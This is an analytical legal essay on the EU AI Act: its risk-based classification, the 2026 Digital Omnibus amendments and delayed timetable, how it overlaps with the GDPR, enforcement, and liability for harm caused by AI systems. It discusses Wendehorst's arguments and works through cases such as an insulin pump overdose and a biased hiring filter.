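Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act are not risk-based. He objects that its risk categories are closed and set in advance, with little empirical evidence, no weighing of risks against benefits and no case-by-case classification. He argues that this leads to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported the research, though that doesn't make the objection wrong. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but nobody has to estimate either for a particular CV-sorting tool before it is classified as high-risk.

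Wendehorst's account of the negotiations partly supports the objection. All sides made concessions, some of them large, to finish before the elections, and a list produced by such bargaining may not reflect where most harm occurs. But her comparison with other products also suggests a reply, since legislators have long graded machines and medical devices by type, and a list lets a company know before it invests which rules it will face. Ebers measures the Act against an ideal of evidence-based grading that ordinary product safety law doesn't fully meet either.

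Article 6(3) partly addresses the objection because it allows an assessment of the individual system. However, this assessment can only remove a system from the high-risk category, applies only to Annex III, and takes no account of benefits. The provider who makes it has an interest in the result. The 2026 amendments made the assessment harder for outsiders to check, since providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons in the EU database. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

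The Act guards against under-regulation by letting the European Commission add uses to Annex III. The Commission can also remove uses, and either kind of change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. New uses must fall within the annex's eight existing areas, because only new legislation can add a ninth. For example, the Commission might be able to add personalised pricing, whose omission Wendehorst criticised in 2021, for some essential services, but an online shop that charges each customer a different price for shoes falls outside all eight areas.

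Ebers thinks the Commission can bring the Act closer to a genuine risk-based approach with guidelines, standards and delegated acts, including changes to Annex III. These tools can correct a badly drawn entry on that list, but resolving the shoe shop example would still require new legislation.

### The law as of December 2026

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, have made the timetable and some of the details in Wendehorst's 2024 article out of date.

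| Rules | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

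The main reasons for the delay were missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The European Parliament reports that the rest are still in development. This is a weakness of the product safety model itself, because a law that leaves the technical detail to standards is hard to comply with until those standards exist.

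High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although frequent updates may make it hard to keep the design unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

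The amendments also narrow the first route to high-risk status. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on someone would be a safety component, but software that only shortens the wait would not. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that manufacturers do not have to meet the same requirement twice.

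The biggest structural change concerns machinery, which Wendehorst had used as an example of the first route. The European Parliament and Council moved it to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. In 2020, Wendehorst and her co-authors recommended leaving physical risks to existing product law. The change is only a partial step in that direction, because the content of the new machinery rules will still come from the AI Act.

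The amended AI Act clarifies that manufacturers of other regulated products need not hire an outside assessor merely because a product contains high-risk AI, provided that the law for that product lets them rely on harmonised standards instead. But those standards, or common specifications that the Commission may adopt in their place, must cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Only one standard has been published so far, so few manufacturers can use this option yet. The law firm White & Case concludes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the later deadlines give businesses more time but do not materially reduce the work.

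The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification are also late. They were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, with practical examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. In early December the guidelines still appeared to be a draft.

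The final version, like the guidelines on the definition, will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities to follow the Commission's approach. A provider who relies on Article 6(3) contrary to one of the Commission's examples would therefore need well-documented reasons.

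## Data protection, enforcement and civil liability

Most AI systems that assess people process personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to them alongside the AI Act. In 2024, Wendehorst wrote that the two laws are "funktionell eng verzahnt" (closely interlocked in function) but follow very different regulatory models.

The GDPR protects the people whose data is processed. An employer that uses an AI hiring tool, for example, needs a legal basis for processing applicants' details, must give applicants access to them on request, and answers to an independent data protection authority. The AI Act regulates the tool as a product and places its heaviest duties on the provider that sells it, which must meet them before the tool is used. In practice, the employer needs information from the provider to comply with both laws. The Act requires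 deployers to use that information when they carry out a data protection impact assessment.

### Where the two laws meet

Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to process personal data must assess the impact in advance if the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for some deployers of high-risk systems: public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk in life and health insurance. Wendehorst notes that this assessment is required in addition to the data protection assessment but may overlap with it.

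A bank that introduces credit scoring software will usually need both a data protection impact assessment and a fundamental rights impact assessment. In the first, it examines what happens to customers' data, for instance whether it collects more than it needs. In the second, it must set out which groups the system could harm, how staff will oversee it and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. It must report the results of the fundamental rights assessment to the market surveillance authority, but has to consult the data protection authority only if a high risk remains. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, warn of duplication and recommend that authorities recognise one assessment for the purposes of the other. The Act also leaves a gap, because a private employer with a high-risk hiring tool usually needs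 only the data protection assessment, and risk alone hardly explains why a bank has to do more.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation if a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system from Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind them. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice extended these rules to credit scores on which a bank relies heavily.

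Article 86 also covers decisions that a human really makes with the system's help. If a recruiter reads a ranking, interviews five people and then chooses one, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions probably does not apply, but Article 86 can. Article 86 applies only to systems on the Annex III list, so a customer who wants to know how an online shop calculated a personalised price has to rely on the GDPR. The scope of the right is complicated, and *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025) covers the duty to explain in 60 pages.

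Wendehorst finds it surprising that Article 86 has no express exception for law enforcement, and thinks this may be a drafting error. The Act does make special provision for the police in a related duty: deployers must inform people that they are using a high-risk system, but the police follow existing data protection rules instead. Read literally, Article 86 could allow a suspect to ask how a police system had weighed the evidence. The omission may matter less than it seems, because Article 86(2) allows exceptions in other EU law or in national law, though a legislature has to create them.

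Police need a separate legal basis for live face recognition, because the AI Act doesn't supply one and police data falls under another law, Directive 2016/680. Wendehorst describes the Act's rules as only the outermost limit of what is permissible. If the Austrian police wanted to scan faces at a Vienna railway station to find a kidnapped child, they would need a national law and an authorisation, and normally also a fundamental rights impact assessment and an entry for the system in an EU database. They would also have to limit the search to the people and places strictly necessary, and notify both the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. Austria could also adopt stricter rules than the Act's.

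Wendehorst also uses data protection case law to determine the AI Act's scope. The Act leaves national security to the member states, and the GDPR has a similar exception, which the Court of Justice reads narrowly. The Court refused to apply it to road traffic, elections and even a parliamentary committee investigating a police agency for state protection. Wendehorst concludes that the AI Act fully covers ordinary law enforcement, asylum and border control, but that some counter-terrorism cases are unclear.

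By early 2026, Wendehorst was critical of how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In the Science Media Center's press briefing *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, she said that lawmakers had long treated the GDPR as a sacred cow. She said they had declared it unaffected by the AI Act, although it could not be, and had then created special data protection rules in two places. She probably meant the permission to process sensitive data to detect bias and the rule on reusing personal data in regulatory sandboxes. A company checking whether its hiring filter disadvantages an ethnic minority, for example, may need data on ethnic origin. The GDPR generally forbids processing such data, so the company has to work through both laws.

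Wendehorst had already proposed a more ambitious solution in 2024, a 27-page academic draft for an "AI Data Protection Regulation" that would also amend the AI Act (Wendehorst 2025, *Publikationen*).

### Enforcement and individual rights

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The national authorities can demand documents and order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the higher figure applies.

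This kind of enforcement works well for a fault that recurs in every copy of a product, because an inspector who finds it can protect all future users. It does less for someone who has already suffered from a single bad decision. As proposed in 2021, the Act gave such people no rights of their own. Wendehorst (2022) pointed out in *AI liability in Europe*, a paper for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, that it therefore offered no private enforcement, unlike the GDPR.

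The negotiators later added a few individual rights, mainly the right to an explanation and a right to complain to a market surveillance authority. Wendehorst calls these rights foreign to product safety law and writes that they crept in during the negotiations. The right to complain is weak, because a market surveillance authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. A data protection authority, by contrast, must investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent and report the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if the authority does nothing.

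Germans also disagree about which authority should do this work. A draft law from autumn 2025 gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, with an independent chamber there for sensitive areas such as biometrics and law enforcement. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, objected at the Science Media Center briefing that the Act assigns these areas to data protection authorities, so the draft might breach EU law. Article 74(8) may give Germany a defence, because it also allows other authorities that meet the same conditions of independence. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), reached the Bundestag in March.

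Wendehorst said at the briefing that it was too early to judge enforcement because many member states had not yet passed the necessary laws and their authorities were only starting work. She also thought enforcing the Act against large companies from outside the EU had become harder in Donald Trump's second term as US president. Most high-risk duties are now postponed until December 2027 or later, so there has still been little enforcement.

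### Compensation outside the AI Act

Anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation under the GDPR itself, including for non-material harm such as distress. The AI Act creates no such right, partly because it is modelled on product safety law, which traditionally leaves compensation to separate liability rules. In 2024, Wendehorst expected compensation to come from the new Product Liability Directive and from national fault liability, which an AI Liability Directive might modify.

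The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Parliament was divided. Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that Axel Voss, the member in charge, defended the directive as a way to combine 27 national liability laws but would consider dropping it if it added no value. In 2025 the Commission proposed to withdraw it, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* reports that the EU has since withdrawn it.

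The Product Liability Directive did become law, and it makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products. It expressly covers software, which had been in doubt under its 1985 predecessor. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for transposing it into national law. The directive applies only to products that enter the market after that date, so there are no cases under it yet. Germany's Bundestag first debated a transposition bill on 4 March 2026, and the law is scheduled to enter into force on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). If a member state misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely on the directive directly against a private manufacturer, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

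A breach of the AI Act can help a claimant under this directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes a defect. If the harm is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions.

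In the Cambridge handbook chapter *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Wendehorst (2022) argues that not every breach should have this effect. She distinguishes requirements that make a system safe, such as accuracy and robustness, from those that only document its safety. A system with incomplete logs may work perfectly well, so she would not treat the missing information as a defect, but would presume that it was unfavourable to the manufacturer. Similarly, under the directive, a court presumes a defect if a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.

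A breach can also support a fault-based claim under national law. A court may see it as carelessness or, in Germany, as the violation of a law that protects individuals. Wendehorst (2026) warned the Bundestag's legal affairs committee about this in April 2026, in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. She wrote that German courts can develop producers' liability themselves from the general clauses of tort law. They could ease or even reverse the burden of proof, which would bring the result close to product liability. New duties such as those in the AI Act could then create liability risks that nobody can fully foresee.

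A claimant who relies on the AI Act may first have to prove that the software is an AI system. At the Science Media Center briefing, Wendehorst said that the Commission's guidelines had made this harder to determine. The Product Liability Directive avoids part of this problem because it covers all kinds of software.

### An injured patient and two rejected applicants

The main argument of Wendehorst's chapter is that safety risks and fundamental rights risks need different liability rules. The law normally protects people from physical injury, whoever causes it, but losing a job opportunity is not a legal wrong in itself, since every appointment disappoints the other applicants. Wendehorst therefore criticises a 2020 European Parliament proposal for strict liability, meaning liability without fault or defect, for listed high-risk systems. If recruitment software had been on the list, an employer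 could have owed a candidate compensation for lost income even if the software had rejected them for good reasons. Liability for fundamental rights risks needs a standard for deciding when a disappointing decision is also wrongful.

Three cases can test this argument. In the first, an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a child an overdose. In the second, a hiring filter ranks women lower because it learned from a company's past hires, most of them men. In the third, the same filter misreads the dates on a CV and rejects the best candidate. The results in the table are inferences from the rules.

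| Basis of claim | Injured child | Rejected woman | Misread CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, against the manufacturer | No | No |
| Anti-discrimination law | No | Yes, against the employer | No |
| GDPR | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| National fault liability | Possible | Possible | Doubtful |

If the pump's manufacturer sold it for children but trained the software almost entirely on data from adults, this would probably breach the AI Act's requirement of representative data, and the presumptions of defect and causation could then apply. Parents who lack technical evidence can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose it. An obvious malfunction in normal use also leads to a presumption of defect, even without a breach of the Act. In the 2022 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Wendehorst suggested both disclosure duties and an inference from clear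 malfunction. She told the Bundestag that she had also shared her own draft of a revised directive with the Commission in 2021 or 2022, though this does not prove that the rules came from her.

The AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices start only in August 2028. The Commission has also proposed removing medical devices from the Act's scope, according to HLC's *EU liability landscape shifts as AI-enabled devices face diverging MDR, PLD rules*. The child would still have protection in either case, because a breach of medical device law can trigger the same presumption. A hospital that ignored the pump's instructions might also be liable for fault.

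The rejected woman cannot use the Product Liability Directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. General tort law may not help either. *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* notes that in many states tort law does not compensate purely financial loss.

Wendehorst sees an "accountability gap" when an AI system, rather than an employee, makes a mistake. An employer may be liable for an employee's mistake, but courts generally refuse to apply the same rules to machines. A company could therefore "hide behind the AI" by proving that it bought the system from a recognised provider and monitored it properly. Wendehorst proposes a general rule that would attribute a system's malfunction to its deployer, just as the law attributes an employee's mistake to the employer.

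The discrimination case supports the argument for different rules, but also shows that the gap is narrower than Wendehorst's account suggests. In the Dekker case of 1990, the Court of Justice held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination does not depend on fault. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The employer therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it bought the filter from a reputable company. Evidence is the harder problem, because the applicant sees only one rejection. An explanation under Article 86 or a request for data under the GDPR may help.

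The gap is wider for the misread CV, since the error does not involve sex, ethnic origin or another protected characteristic. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but the employer can avoid liability by proving that it was not responsible for the error. Wendehorst's rule would treat the filter's error like a clerk's carelessness. But an applicant often has no claim when a clerk misreads a CV, and the Wendehorst chapter accepts that this kind of liability can go no further than the deployer's own duties under national law. If the law already makes banks liable for a clerk's similar mistake, the rule would do more for the bank customer in the Ada Lovelace Institute paper, who has to sell a business cheaply after flawed software refuses a loan.

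The distinction is also better suited to classifying harms than systems. Manipulation is a typical fundamental rights risk, but if it makes someone clinically depressed, it injures their health. In the 2026 statement, Wendehorst asked German lawmakers to clarify that all digital products count as products. Otherwise, it might remain uncertain whether product liability covers addiction, depression or suicidality caused by the design of online games or social media. The same app could therefore raise both kinds of claim, depending on what happened to the user.

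### The case against further AI liability rules

Wendehorst makes some of the best arguments against a general AI liability law. In the Ada Lovelace Institute paper, she observes that most machines likely to cause serious accidents, such as cars, trains and aircraft, already fall under strict liability in most EU countries. Lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones are among the few exceptions, and lawmakers could simply extend existing rules to them. If a cleaning robot suddenly knocks someone over, a judge would probably infer a defect without demanding an analysis of its code. She also questions whether the EU needs another law if it adds little to national law. The new Product Liability Directive has since strengthened that objection by making such cases easier to prove.

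Wendehorst argues against imposing strict liability only on machines driven by AI, because someone injured by a large cleaning machine suffers the same harm whether a person or software steered it. Stricter fault liability could also be unfair to consumers. For example, the owner of a robot lawnmower might have to pay for an accident because they could not prove that they had installed every update.

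The opposing case in Simmons & Simmons is that an AI Liability Directive would not have required companies to change how they design their systems. They would probably have needed insurance, but the Commission estimates that 85% of products and services sold in the EU already have it. The directive would also have covered bias and discrimination, which is a fair point because product liability leaves them out. Although the withdrawn proposal would have made some claims easier to prove, it kept the requirement of fault. A deployer who had done everything properly could therefore still have avoided liability, which was the gap that worried Wendehorst most.

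The German government wanted to transpose the Product Liability Directive without additions, which it regarded as good for business. Wendehorst calls this largely a fallacy, because courts can still expand liability themselves. The European Law Institute had proposed that the directive include liability for breaches of product safety duties. According to Wendehorst, EU lawmakers left this out partly to avoid making the planned AI Liability Directive redundant. That plan has since been withdrawn, so the EU has neither. Wendehorst suggests that Germany could introduce liability for such breaches on its own, which would give companies there more certainty but would also add to the differences between national laws that the AI Liability Directive was supposed to reduce.
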